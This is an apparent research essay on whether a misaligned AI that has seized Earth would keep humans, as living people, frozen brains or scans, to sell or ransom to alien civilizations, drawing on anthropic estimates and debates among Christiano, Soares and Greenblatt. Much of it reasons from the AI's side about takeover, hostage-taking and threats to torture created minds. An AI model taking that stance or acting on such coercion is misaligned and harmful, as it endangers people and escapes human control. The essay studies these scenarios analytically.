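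SIA can favour an emptier universe over a crowded one, as a comment under Finnveden's essay shows. Suppose that on one theory Earth is certain to have life and no other planet has it, while on another every planet has life with 50 percent probability. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, because it makes our existence twice as likely.

Tristan Cook put both rules through a single model in the Center on Long-Term Risk replication of Hanson's work. He tried three sets of starting assumptions, which differ in how many hard steps they expect. These are his estimates of the chance that we are alone in the observable universe, given our date, our planet and an empty sky:

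| Starting assumptions | SIA | SSA, young civilizations only | SSA, all observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few hard steps | under 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Balanced | under 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
| Many hard steps | under 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

The single simulated universe that best fits the evidence under both rules has about 7,000 expanding civilizations per volume the size of the observable universe. This puts neighbours roughly 4 billion light-years apart, well beyond Hanson's range. SSA still favours solitude overall, because Cook's starting assumptions include so many scenarios in which we are alone.

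### Is humanity's date typical?

Hanson and colleagues also used SSA, without calling it that, and concluded that neighbours exist. Cook thinks they reached that conclusion by switching reference classes halfway through. They compare Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long when they estimate the number of hard steps, but they compare us with civilizations on all planets, including any around stars that shine for trillions of years, to show that humans are early.

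The argument is weaker if it uses the same reference class throughout, whether that class is planets like Earth or all planets. Among planets like Earth, humans aren't especially early, because star formation is winding down and nearly all the civilizations on such planets will have appeared within about 50 billion years. Among all planets, the date we appeared and our planet's short life are evidence that there are few hard steps, or that long-lived planets don't produce civilizations. In both cases, aliens are less necessary to explain why we appeared when we did.

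Hanson disputed the critique. Cook stood by the objection but granted that biology gives separate reasons to expect many hard steps, and that he had been naive to ignore them in his starting assumptions. I think the objection weakens Hanson's inference from the date at which we appeared, but does not show that the universe is empty.

Red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, matter a great deal under SSA because they can shine for up to 20 trillion years. If their planets can host advanced life, our living so early, beside a short-lived yellow star, is very odd unless something prevents most later civilizations from appearing. When Cook assumes that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, and spreads his other starting assumptions evenly, the SSA chance that we are alone falls to 59 percent.

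### Were there any hard steps?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions the assumption behind Hanson's power law. Carter's original argument started from the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, although nothing obvious links the pace of evolution to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared much earlier, and Carter could think of nothing that would have delayed us. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that Earth is a rare exception.

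Mills and colleagues think humans evolved late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for them. It was at first unsuitable for complex cells and animals too, and on their account each evolutionary step became likely once the environment allowed it.

Mills and colleagues concede that the record fits the hard-steps model. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest are only two or three times the shortest. But these steps are thought improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, and a step can look unique because the other lineages that took it died out. Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have falsified it. Popular Science's *New theory ups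 the odds that intelligent aliens exist* describes their paper as a qualitative review, so the paper doesn't translate directly into a new value for n.

If intelligence evolves easily, civilizations are more common, but the AI would not necessarily have more of them to trade with. Many Earth-like planets are billions of years older than ours. If intelligence reliably appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and a fair share of civilizations then expanded, one of them should have reached us long ago. None seems to have done so, which suggests that if intelligence evolves easily, very few civilizations expand. The AI might then find many civilizations nearby but hardly any with resources to offer.

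### Civilizations that stay hidden

The philosopher Magnus Vinding has suggested that advanced civilizations may exist and keep themselves hidden. Olson considers a version in which they expand by stealth until late in cosmic history to avoid influencing potential competitors, but doesn't find it compelling. Searches don't entirely rule it out. The largest survey that Cook and Sandberg cite looked for waste heat from 100,000 galaxies and found no civilization using more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight. A civilization using less could have gone undetected. The survey also covered only as many galaxies as the low end of Hanson's range for a single civilization's territory.

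To allow for hidden neighbours, Cook repeats his calculations assuming only that we are not inside anyone's territory. In the case with long-lived planets, this lowers the SSA chance of being alone from 59 to 40 percent.

His second run still excludes a civilization that already controls our part of the galaxy and has left Earth alone. If one exists, the AI could first encounter it within years of its first launch, instead of after a billion years. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely it is that such a civilization exists.

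### Civilizations too far apart to meet

Some civilizations could exist but be too far away to ever meet the AI. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so even light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away, a limit called the cosmic event horizon. The region inside it makes up about 4.5 percent of the observable universe by volume, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, so most of the galaxies we can see are already out of reach.

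Two civilizations expanding toward each other can meet even if they start up to twice as far apart as either could travel alone. If both set out now at a constant speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, they meet only if their origins are less than about 33v billion light-years apart today. That is 16.5 billion light-years at half the speed of light and 26 billion at 80 percent. A civilization that set out earlier could come from farther away. Finnveden calculates that one that set out 5 billion years ago could reach 2.7 times the volume that we can.

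At 80 percent of light speed, the region from which a neighbour starting now could meet the AI is about 18 percent of the volume of the observable universe. If the observable universe held five or six other expanding civilizations, on average only one would be within range, and the AI would have a better than one in three chance of meeting none. The AI could therefore meet no one without being alone in the observable universe, although this distinction matters only when expanding civilizations are this rare.

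These distances assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration, which maps galaxies to trace how the universe has expanded, reported signs that dark energy may be weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. If the weakening continued, the horizon would move outward, and it could disappear if the acceleration stopped for good.

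Neighbours a billion light-years apart would barely be affected, since expansion adds only a few percent to their wait. An AI with no neighbour inside the present limit might gain one, but only after tens of billions of years. If life is as rare as the sparse end of the Sandberg distribution allows, a tenfold increase in the reachable volume makes up for only one of dozens of orders of magnitude.

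### What the AI could find out in time

The AI would have to decide about humans early, but better telescopes could answer some of these questions by then. According to Centauri Dreams, if there were no hard steps, planets like Earth should show the full range of atmospheres that Earth has had over its history. Finding life that started independently on even one other planet would nearly rule out the possibility that life almost never starts, though intelligence might still be rare. Studying the planets of red dwarfs would help estimate the input that most affects Cook's SSA results.

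Under SIA, Olson's estimate of how often expanding civilizations appear spans about three orders of magnitude. A search of the whole sky that found none would not narrow that range. One detection would narrow it to two orders of magnitude, and ten detections would narrow it to one.

The AI would learn almost nothing by waiting for more light to arrive. In Cook's best-fitting universe, if no expanding civilization is visible now, the chance that light from one reaches Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million. No telescope can show the AI a civilization that began expanding half a billion years ago from a billion light-years away, because light from that expansion has not reached Earth yet.

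Astronomical observations also can't settle whether the AI should use SSA or SIA. If it gave the two rules equal weight and used Cook's balanced assumptions, it would put the chance of being alone at a little over 40 percent. New observations could greatly raise or lower that chance under SSA, but under SIA it would stay close to zero even if a search of the whole sky found nothing. An AI that gave SIA only a 10 percent chance of being the right rule would therefore still put the chance of a meeting at about 10 percent or more.

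## What would the civilizations it meets care about?

Humans are useful to an AI in trade with another civilization only if that civilization wants something humans can supply. Every estimate of what aliens want is a guess from one example, humanity. AI researchers and their readers have put the chance that an unknown alien species is kind at anywhere from about 5 percent to about half. Even a civilization that cares about humans can have better uses for its resources than paying an AI for them.

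### Four kinds of counterparty

Some civilizations might want weak beings that already exist to have their wishes met. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this kindness and gives the example of cows. People care a little about what actual cows want, not just about how cows look or whether the world contains cow-shaped objects. A civilization that felt this way about humans would trade for the particular people the AI had kept, and would want to know what those people hoped for.

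Other civilizations might value the welfare of all sentient beings. Yudkowsky and Soares describe roughly these values as their own in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They care even about minds that run on transistors and are nothing like human minds. A civilization with these values would trade resources to end suffering. It would have less reason to trade for good lives elsewhere, because it could create happy minds at home.

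Curious civilizations, like the alien zookeepers Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, would want humans in order to learn from them. One good record of humans might be enough. The AI could sell the same record to several neighbours, but only until a buyer started reselling it.

Indifferent civilizations want something else and would take humans only to resell them. Hostile ones would rather have humans dead, or worse. In a 2022 essay, Soares imagined ant-people who would like to murder humans and lay eggs in the corpses, and who trade with humans only because humans are too well defended. An AI could trade plenty of matter and territory with the ants, but humans would be worthless in that trade. Soares guessed that many aliens would be grudging trade partners like these and that a smaller number would be friendly.

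| Counterparty | What it would pay for | What holds the price down |
|---|---|---|
| Kind to existing weak beings | Freeing or restoring these particular people | Many other weak beings need help too |
| Values sentient welfare in general | Ending suffering, whoever is suffering | It can create happy minds more cheaply itself |
| Curious about humans | A record or a specimen | One copy may be enough, and others can resell it |
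| Indifferent | Nothing, unless it knows another buyer | It has no use for humans |
| Hostile | Possibly harm to humans | It gains nothing from their safety |

An alien species might be kind without being sentient. Soares suspects that consciousness is an accident of human evolution, and he put the odds at two or three to one against it being widespread among advanced aliens. He also gave a one in four chance that his thinking on this contained huge mistakes. If he is right, civilizations that value sentient welfare may be rare, since a species without feelings has no obvious reason to care about feelings. It could still care whether weaker creatures achieve their goals.

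### How common is a little kindness?

Christiano and Soares argued in 2023 about whether a misaligned AI would care enough about humans to let them live. They weren't discussing alien customers, but most of their arguments apply to any mind that nobody designed to care about humans. Christiano's case for kindness is also easier to make for evolved aliens than for AIs, because evolution produced humans, the only known example of kind minds.

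Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources a mind would use to help weak beings get what they want. He thinks humanity's share is well above a millionth. As he understood Yudkowsky and Soares, they were about 90 percent sure that an AI's share would be less than a trillionth. He found that very confident, given that humanity, the only example available, is at least a million times kinder.

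Even a tiny share of a spacefaring civilization's resources can be large. An average galaxy in Hanson's model has about 100 million stars, so a civilization with a million galaxies owns about 100 trillion stars. A millionth of that is 100 million stars, and a trillionth is 100.

Christiano argued that a mind like ours has many separate wants, and that the more it has, the more likely it is that at least a small part of them are kind. Evolution has no strong tendency to remove that part, because it barely reduces fitness. He also denied that humans were assuming, out of vanity, that aliens share their quirks. Humans ask whether aliens love art only because humans love it, so it would be a mistake to infer from this that aliens probably love it too. But any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind, even if the species isn't kind itself.

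The two sides disagreed most sharply about what made humans kind. Christiano summarized Yudkowsky's explanation as a series of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly. Their neighbours were usually their allies. They understood other people by imagining themselves in the same position, and many came to believe in religions and objective morality. Once humans were clever enough to drop kindness whenever it didn't benefit them, evolution changed them little. Yudkowsky concluded that aliens probably wouldn't become kind in a similar way, and that AIs almost certainly wouldn't.

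Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten things each make a species somewhat kinder, other species will have some of the ten, plus other causes of kindness that humans lack. Adding up many small effects also makes extreme results rarer, so humans are less likely to be an outlier.

How many species are kind depends heavily on whether any one of the causes is enough to produce a little kindness or all of them are needed. Suppose there are ten causes, and each turns up independently in one species out of ten. If any one is enough, 65 percent of species are kind. If all ten are needed, only one species in ten billion is.

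Christiano's reading seems more natural, since each cause on the list seems able to contribute without the others. But the causes probably aren't independent. A solitary species might have no favours to trade, no allies and little practice at imagining what others feel. The share of kind species would then depend mostly on how many are social. That may not be much of a restriction, because a species whose members never cooperated would struggle to build a space probe.

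Christiano granted one reason AIs might be less kind than humans. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness were a serious handicap in training, it would eventually be trained away. This reason doesn't apply to evolved aliens unless they redesign themselves under similar pressure.

### Would their caring do humans any good?

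Soares replied that a mind can care about weak beings in many ways, and that most of those ways would not give humans what they want. For example, an AI might spend a trillionth of its resources on granting wishes, and only the most careful people would survive and be well. It would also have to decide whether to let a baby grow up, since the baby has no opinion about that.

He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship before giving it what it asked for. As with the peaches and apples, someone who cares a little about the fish might still not give them what they want.

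Christiano thought that ordinary people trying to help a weaker species would ask its members what they wanted, and would try something else if they hated the help. He imagined such a species waiting for humans to arrive, with one member insisting that whatever the humans did to improve their society would be about as bad as murder. Christiano thought this fear was misplaced. Respecting other people's preferences usually includes leaving them some control over their own lives, and it's possible to avoid killing them without a complete theory of what is good for them.

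Soares was more worried about creatures who agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers with silly philosophies might commit to them permanently if they had the power. But the exchange moved him somewhat toward thinking that a misaligned AI would keep humans and warp them, and he now put the chance of that at 1 in 1,000 or more.

This part of the dispute matters a great deal to the humans but very little to the AI, because a buyer who wants to turn humans into something they would find horrifying can still pay for them. Soares's point reduces the AI's income only if the buyer's idea of kindness doesn't involve humans at all.

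Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, argued that it might. He doesn't expect a very powerful mind to keep the idea of respecting existing weak beings' preferences after long reflection. People once cared about the wishes of the gods, and they stopped when they came to think there were no gods, without feeling they had become crueller. Habryka suspects that "existing", "weak" and "preferences" may turn out to be similarly confused ideas. He thinks that on reflection he would probably give beings alive in 2022 no more weight than others who could exist instead.

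Greenblatt found this implausible. He thinks most humans or aliens would, after reflection, still want to preserve existing people who did not want to die. He also thinks many would make trades or binding promises before they finished reflecting, so that their earlier values would keep some influence.

Habryka's objection is more serious for alien buyers than for an AI that has just taken over Earth, because a civilization that the AI meets after a billion years may have had hundreds of millions of years to think. If he is right, a civilization that started out kind to existing beings may by then prefer other minds entirely, in which case it would offer much less for humans.

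### Where the 5 percent comes from

The best-known number in this debate is a 5 percent chance that aliens are nice. Christiano attributed it to Yudkowsky, paraphrasing his view as perhaps 5 percent for aliens and about zero for AIs. Yudkowsky used the same figure later that year in a debate with the programmer George Hotz. When Hotz suggested that humanity would be dead if aliens turned up, Yudkowsky said that it depended on the aliens, and that if he knew nothing else about them, he might give them "something like a five percent chance of being nice".

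The paraphrase is therefore accurate, but the number is an offhand answer to a different question. Hotz was asking whether aliens who could kill everyone on Earth would choose not to. The 5 percent could be too low for the share of civilizations that care a little, since one that would take the solar system for itself might still spend a billionth of its resources on buying back a few scans. It could also be too high for the share that would pay, since a civilization that would spare a species might not buy it from someone else.

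Other people who followed the debate gave higher numbers, though none of them had a model. One reader started at about 5 percent and went somewhat higher after reading Christiano's argument about independent causes. Another gave visiting aliens at least an even chance of being as wise about morality as the wisest humans.

Yudkowsky said little in the exchange between Christiano and Soares, but he mentioned that he sometimes tells people they might be "stored and sold to aliens a billion years later". He thought this covered most of the hopes and fears involved.

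### Who would be in charge?

The AI might meet evolved beings, AIs that carry out their wishes, or AIs that replaced them. It is least likely to meet evolved beings that have no superintelligence of their own. Soares put the odds at four to one that a humanity that never built superintelligence would eventually fall to aliens or to an AI that aliens had built. Other species without superintelligence would face the same danger.

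The main question is therefore how often a species aligns its AI. Soares guessed "wildly" that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He thinks many aliens may be smarter, more coherent or better coordinated than humans were at the same stage. A species with a hive mind, for example, would have no rivals racing to build AI first.

If an aligned AI shares its makers' values, and AIs that replaced their makers never care about humans, then the share of civilizations that care is the share of species that solve alignment multiplied by the share of species that are kind. The table also gives the chance that at least one of a dozen direct neighbours cares, assuming their fates are independent.

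| Species that align their AI | Caring share, if 5% of species are kind | At least one of 12 | Caring share, if 50% are kind | At least one of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 6% | 5% | 46% |
| 67% (Soares's guess) | 3.3% | 33% | 33% | 99% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 42% | 45% | 99.9% |

Every input to the table is a guess. The assumption about AIs that replaced their makers matters most when alignment is rare. If 5 percent of species were kind and even 1 percent of those AIs cared about weak beings, the caring AIs in the top row would outnumber the caring aligned civilizations by about twenty to one. Christiano's argument about slivers of kindness would then matter more than the aliens' own values.

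Independence is a poor assumption because alignment may be easy for nearly everyone or hard for nearly everyone. Soares made a similar point in 2022, writing that a 20 percent chance of success for humanity doesn't mean that 20 percent of civilizations like ours will succeed. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, one in which 90 percent of species align their AI and one in which 1 percent do, and that half of all species are kind in either case. On average, about 45 percent of species align their AI. If a dozen neighbours each did so independently at that rate, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one was kind and had aligned its AI. Because they would mostly succeed or fail together, the chance is only 53 percent.

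The AI's own misalignment is also evidence, because it means that the one species the AI knows about failed to align its AI. In this example, that evidence lowers the probability that alignment is easy from 50 percent to about 9 percent, and the chance of a caring neighbour falls to 14 percent. The drop would be smaller if the AI thought that humans had failed for reasons specific to them, such as a race between companies.

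The share of neighbours that are aligned also depends on which civilizations choose to expand. If two-thirds of species align their AI but only half of those spread through space, while every misaligned AI does, aligned civilizations make up only half of the neighbours.

Meeting civilizations farther away would improve the AI's prospects. If it met 4,000 of them, in line with Hanson's guess, and 0.5 percent cared about humans, it would have about 20 possible customers. At 0.05 percent, it would have two on average. Most of these customers would be far away, but the indifferent civilizations in between might act as middlemen.

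### Does expansion favour indifference?

Competition might weed out caring civilizations before the AI met any. Jim Buhler examined this possibility in 2023 under the name "grabby values". If some values help civilizations spread, the civilizations that own most of space will tend to have those values, whatever most species start out wanting.

A similar process could happen inside a single civilization. Suppose many AIs compete for resources and build successors. The ones that seize resources fastest leave the most successors, and any that set something aside for weaker beings fall slightly behind. A small amount of caring then lasts only if the AIs had it at the start and learn to make binding agreements before many generations pass.

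Greenblatt answered that an AI can care about something else and still put expansion first. An AI that wants power in order to help weak beings later would take the same steps during the race as one that wants only power. It can put off helping them until nobody can take its territory away. He allowed an exception for an all-out race with no agreements, where protecting weak beings might take more resources than a very slightly kind AI was willing to give up.

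The numbers mostly support Greenblatt. Suppose a civilization spends a millionth of its resources on kindness, and this slows its frontier by a millionth. After a billion years at half the speed of light, the frontier has travelled 500 million light-years and is 500 light-years behind where it would have been, which is far less than the width of a galaxy. The speed of light also limits how much an unkind rival could gain by spending more on speed.

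Expansion probably selects much more strongly for wanting more of everything than for indifference. Civilizations content with a few stars stay quiet, so the AI's trading partners would mostly be ones that always have a use for another galaxy. They needn't be indifferent, because many goals, including kind ones, would lead a civilization to keep expanding. But their endless use for resources would likely make them harder to sell to.

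In a 2025 series comparing humanity with other civilizations, Maxime Riché treats humanity and the other species that could spread through space as random draws from the same pool, so unless we learn that we are unusual, we should expect their futures to be about as valuable as ours. A reader asked whether this meant that letting a misaligned AI loose would be just as good, and he replied that misaligned AIs don't come from that pool.

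Riché reasons that the best estimate of how much an average alien species would give in exchange for humans is how much humans would give in exchange for aliens. This is a sensible starting point, but humans are a single sample, which shows nothing about how much other species vary. The AI's neighbours also come from a narrower pool than the one Riché considers, because they are only the species, or the AIs that replaced them, that actually expanded.

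Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that most possible minds would not share cosmopolitan values, by which they mean valuing forms of life very different from one's own. That is probably true, but evolved minds aren't a random sample of possible minds. Soares expects evolved aliens to have more in common with humans than misaligned AIs do, though he wouldn't be surprised to find no overlap at all.

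### Why caring need not mean paying

In 2022, Soares considered whether hypothetical beings who run our universe as a simulation might reward an AI for sparing people. He asked why anyone would choose to save humanity in particular: "Why us, rather than giant gold obelisks?" Such beings could reward the AI for any number of other things, and however little they cared, their concern would be divided among all of them. They would also have to provide for many possible AIs with different goals. He thought aliens at the border of the AI's territory were a simpler hope, because they could see what this AI wanted and offer it exactly that in exchange.

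Even at the border, humans would be competing with many other weak species for the buyer's resources, and some of those species might belong to the same AI. In a parable in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI from Earth that tears apart the stars of young alien civilizations as it spreads. An AI that kept records of humans for sale would probably keep records of those aliens too. If it had 1,000 species to sell, and a kind neighbour with 100 trillion stars set aside a millionth of them for all 1,000, humanity's share would be 100,000 stars. That is still a lot to offer for a file that takes almost no resources to copy, but the neighbour may have its own weak species to look after first.

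Buyers who value welfare in general have an even easier alternative, which is to create happy people of their own. Suppose it costs one unit of resources to give a billion people good lives, and the AI wants 10 units for a billion scans. The buyer would spend 11 units to get a billion happy people, when the same 11 units could create 11 billion. If it doesn't mind who they are, it shouldn't pay anything for the scans. The calculation changes if the people are suffering and only payment will stop it, so these civilizations are more likely to pay in response to a threat than to an offer of sale.

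How much a civilization will pay also depends on whether its values are linear or saturating. With linear values, each extra star is worth as much as the last, so a civilization that thinks rescuing humans is worth 100 stars will pay up to 100 stars however many it owns. With saturating values, extra stars become less and less important. A standard way to model this is to suppose that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, so that the value of owning R stars is the natural logarithm of R. If rescuing humans is worth v on the same scale, the most the civilization would pay is

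p = R × (1 − e⁻ᵛ)

which is almost exactly v × R when v is small. Set v at one millionth. A civilization with one average galaxy, or 100 million stars, would pay up to 100 stars, the same as the linear one. A civilization with a million such galaxies would pay up to 100 million stars, while a linear one of the same size would still stop at 100. These are the most each would pay, and the price they settle on could be much lower.

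The best customer is therefore a huge civilization that has nearly everything it wants. Such civilizations may be rare, because a civilization with nearly everything it wants has less reason to expand. Some might expand anyway, to guard against shortages or dangerous neighbours.

People disagree about whether their own values saturate, so that more resources eventually add little. Soares guessed that one big universe full of people is more than twice as good as two small ones, because more people can enjoy each other's company, though he was unsure whether humanity's values would saturate on so large a scale. A commenter called the guess "astronomically wrong" and expected to be nearly satisfied with a tiny fraction of the available resources. Someone else objected that this confuses how many people one would like to meet with how many it is good to have alive.

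Soares nevertheless expects that humans could be buyers. He suggested that if humanity survived and met a misaligned AI that had killed its makers, humans might buy the makers' stored minds and run them again. He thought this might be a better use of humanity's resources than paying AIs in other universes to spare people there. He also imagined ant-people about to wipe out a harmless younger species, the Fuzzies, on a planet in ant territory. He wrote that humans should bargain for the Fuzzies' rights, since settling a conflict by trade takes fewer resources than war.

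However, Soares thinks that if humanity's territory turned out to be three times the size of an alien neighbour's, humans probably shouldn't give up a third of their stars to make the division equal, because humans would do more good with those stars. Any stars a buyer gives a misaligned AI would go to something the buyer probably considers worthless, so a civilization that agreed with Soares might trade a few stars for the stored minds but refuse to trade many.

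Not everyone in a civilization has to agree to a trade, so long as those who do have resources of their own. Christiano suggests thinking of a mind with mixed desires as an economy, in which the mind's kindness is the share of participants who are kind. A civilization can be thought of in the same way. If a group that cared about humans owned one millionth of a territory of a million average galaxies, it would have 100 million stars to trade. The AI would only have to find that group and make it an offer.

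Groups that care about the humans might each wait for another group to pay for the rescue, since it would satisfy everyone who wanted the humans safe, including those who contributed nothing. The rest of the civilization may also forbid the purchase, either because it doesn't want a neighbouring AI to get stronger or because it suspects that paying would encourage the AI to take more hostages.

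## Would the AI need living humans, or would scans and newly made minds do?

What the AI has to keep depends on whether it plans to sell humans or threaten to harm them. A buyer that wants particular people back needs at least their scans, because no later technology can recover someone who died and left no record. If a civilization objects to all suffering, the AI can threaten to create new minds and make them suffer, so it needs no humans. Only a buyer that cares about an unbroken life, or an unbroken human history, would insist on people who had stayed alive.

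### Five things the AI could keep

| What the AI keeps | Who would accept it | What disappears for good otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A living population on Earth | Buyers that want human history to continue where it began | That history, and every species and place nobody recorded |
| People in shelters or stasis | Buyers that want the original bodies and brains | Physical continuity, and any detail an early scan misses |
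| Running uploads | Buyers that want people to go on living and don't mind how | The years those people would have lived, and whatever they would have made |
| Unrun scans | Buyers that want particular people restored, and most curious ones | The people themselves, with their memories and characters |
| Knowledge of how to make human-like minds | Curious buyers that want a typical specimen | Reliable knowledge of what humans were like |

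An indifferent civilization would take whichever form its own customers wanted.

The AI can switch to an option lower in this table at any time, but it can only partly reverse the switch. It can scan a living person later, and it can run a scan or grow a new body for it, but the restored person would still have a gap in their life, possibly of a billion years. With only general knowledge of human minds, it couldn't bring back any particular person. The worst mistake for an AI that doesn't know who its buyers will be is therefore to let people die before scanning them.

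Stasis could help an AI that has only just taken over and can't yet scan brains well. The AI might be able to freeze brains, or fix them chemically, and then scan the same brains again as its methods improved.

The number of people scanned matters more to some buyers than to others. A few thousand scans might satisfy a civilization that only wanted humans to exhibit. But a civilization that cared about each person would regard everyone the AI failed to scan as permanently dead, and the people it restored would want their missing families. It could therefore offer much less than half as much for half of humanity as for everyone.

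### Hostages that aren't human

Suppose a counterparty thinks an hour of agony is equally bad whoever suffers it. The AI sets aside enough computers to run a billion minds and threatens to torture those minds unless the counterparty meets its demands. They could be human uploads, a billion copies of one upload, or minds the AI designed for the purpose. The counterparty would expect the same amount of suffering in each case, so it would give up as much to prevent it. The threat would be just as strong if the AI had killed every human and kept no records. It could be stronger, since if a designed mind needed a tenth of the computing power of an upload, the AI could threaten ten times as many.

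Humans therefore don't increase what the AI can get from a civilization that cares about welfare in general. The civilization wouldn't trade for them, because it can make happy minds at home with fewer resources, and the AI can threaten the civilization without them.

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, said humans would matter only if aliens would be sad that humans no longer existed, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. The reader thought this was a very specific requirement, and put only 5 to 10 percent on an AI keeping humans because of aliens, counting both aliens it would meet and aliens it could only predict. They gave no model for the number, but the condition seems right, and it applies to threats as well as sales. A civilization that would mourn these particular people loses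 something if the AI deletes their scans, and newly made minds can't replace them.

Humans are better hostages than minds the AI builds only if the counterparty treats beings that were already there differently from beings made for ransom. The kindness toward existing weak beings that Christiano had in mind doesn't quite meet this condition, because a mind built as a hostage exists as soon as it runs, and a kind civilization may care what it wants. But the counterparty has a practical reason to treat the two differently. Paying for manufactured hostages encourages the AI to make more, whereas only about eight billion people will be alive when the AI takes over, and no payment can raise that number.

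Humans might also be more convincing victims. A counterparty could doubt that a mind designed by its enemy feels anything, especially if it agrees with Soares that consciousness is probably rare. Humans evolved and were arguing about consciousness long before the AI existed, which is some evidence that they are conscious. But the AI would probably do better with minds modelled on the counterparty's own species, if it could learn enough about that species, because the counterparty would have little doubt that such minds could suffer.

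### The argument over scans

The most detailed exchange about which form an AI would choose is in the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. A critic accepted that an AI has some reason to keep humans in case it can trade them, but didn't see why this would lead to people straightforwardly surviving, and thought even a 10 percent chance of that was too high.

The critic first argued that scans would keep the AI's options open. When the AI has to decide, it won't yet have built its largest computers, and it won't know which aliens exist or what they would offer. Scans suit the widest range of buyers, because the AI can use its records to rebuild a solar system full of living people if a buyer wants one. It loses only buyers who insist on the original, never interrupted, which the critic called "a very weirdly specific thing to care that strongly about".

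The critic's second argument was that scans would attract more bidders than a living population. Only a very specific sort of altruist would bid for living humans, but curious zookeepers would also bid for scans, raising the price even if the altruists won. If an altruist would pay up to 100 stars and a zookeeper up to 60, the altruist might win with an offer of one star when bidding alone, but would have to offer more than 60 against the zookeeper.

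This works less well for scans than the critic suggests, because the AI can sell copies to both the altruist and the zookeeper. The altruist then needs to outbid the zookeeper only if it wants to keep humans out of the zoo. In that case, it is buying exclusive rights, and the AI would have to prove that it wasn't selling the same scans elsewhere.

Greenblatt found it surprising that the highest bidder would want to do something to humans that those humans consider about as bad as death. He asked about buyers who want to respect people's wishes, at least until those people have had time to reflect. He thought such buyers would naturally object to uploading people who regard uploading as death, unless there was no better option. Keeping those people physically alive would take only slightly more resources. He expected much of the effort to save humans to come from a wish to satisfy their actual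 preferences.

The critic replied that even with plenty of generous bidders, humans might not get exactly what they want. The bidders might provide "a pretty nice zoo" designed partly for other purposes. The critic suspected that aliens would treat human choices more like the choices of trees than those of dogs. Someone who wants to help a tree gives it light and water without asking its permission. The critic granted that respect for others' boundaries is probably more common than most values, but buyers could apply it in many ways, and aliens might want a vast range of things.

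Human preferences are also less uniform than Greenblatt's argument requires. The critic thought that many people, once they understood the choice, would prefer a comfortable simulated life to a bare shelter. Another commenter thought that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to an alien zoo. A buyer that respected those people's wishes might pay the AI to delete their scans.

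Soares told Greenblatt on Twitter that he thought selling backups to aliens was too specific an outcome to be very likely, and that most versions of it would include a step most people would call death.

The critic has the better argument about what the AI should keep if it can keep only one thing, because scans serve most buyers and the AI must choose before it knows who the buyers are. But if the AI can scan people without destroying their brains, it can store the scans for zookeepers and also leave the people alive for Greenblatt's buyers. Those buyers then don't have to outbid anyone, and only have to offer enough to make up for the few extra resources needed to keep bodies alive.

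One commenter expected the AI to leave its scanned humans paused until it met someone who valued them, which might never happen. But Greenblatt thought that running some of them would take so few resources that any motive at all would be enough. Even if a buyer wanted an untouched original, the AI could run a copy and leave the stored file unchanged.

### Half a billion light-years from Earth

People on Earth would be almost useless in a negotiation at the frontier. In the earlier example of two civilizations a billion light-years apart, both spreading at half the speed of light, an order from the frontier to release or hurt Earth's humans would arrive 1.5 billion years after the AI set out. The counterparty would wait another half a billion years to see whether the order had been carried out.

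The brightening sun will end complex life on Earth in about 1.1 billion years, so the order would arrive about 400 million years too late unless the AI had shaded or moved the planet. The inhabitants would also have changed, since 60 million generations, at 25 years each, would separate them from the people alive at the takeover. A buyer that cared about those earlier people would find them on Earth only if the AI had kept them in stasis or stopped them from ageing.

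To have anything to bargain with, the AI needs humans at the frontier before it meets aliens, and scans are by far the easiest to move. Suppose a scan takes up one petabyte, or ten bytes for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, and the AI packs data as tightly as DNA could in theory, at about 450,000 petabytes per gram. Scans of eight billion people would then weigh about 18 kilograms. By Armstrong and Sandberg's formula, a probe carrying them and using fusion to stop from half light speed would weigh about 12 tonnes at launch. With eight billion frozen brains instead, at 1.4 kilograms each, the launch mass would be nearly 8 billion tonnes. The petabyte is a guess, but even if a scan had to be a thousand times larger, the brains would still be about 600,000 times heavier to send.

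The first probes don't have to carry the scans, because the AI can transmit them later. A signal travels at the speed of light and overtakes a slower frontier. If the origins are D billion light-years apart and both frontiers move at a fraction v of light speed, the last moment to transmit from Earth is

(D/2) × (1/v − 1)

billion years after launch, ignoring the expansion of the universe. With D = 1, that gives the AI 500 million years at half light speed, 125 million at 80 percent and 5 million at 99 percent. It could keep people in shelters or their brains in stasis, spend a few thousand years learning to scan them properly, and still get the files to the border in time.

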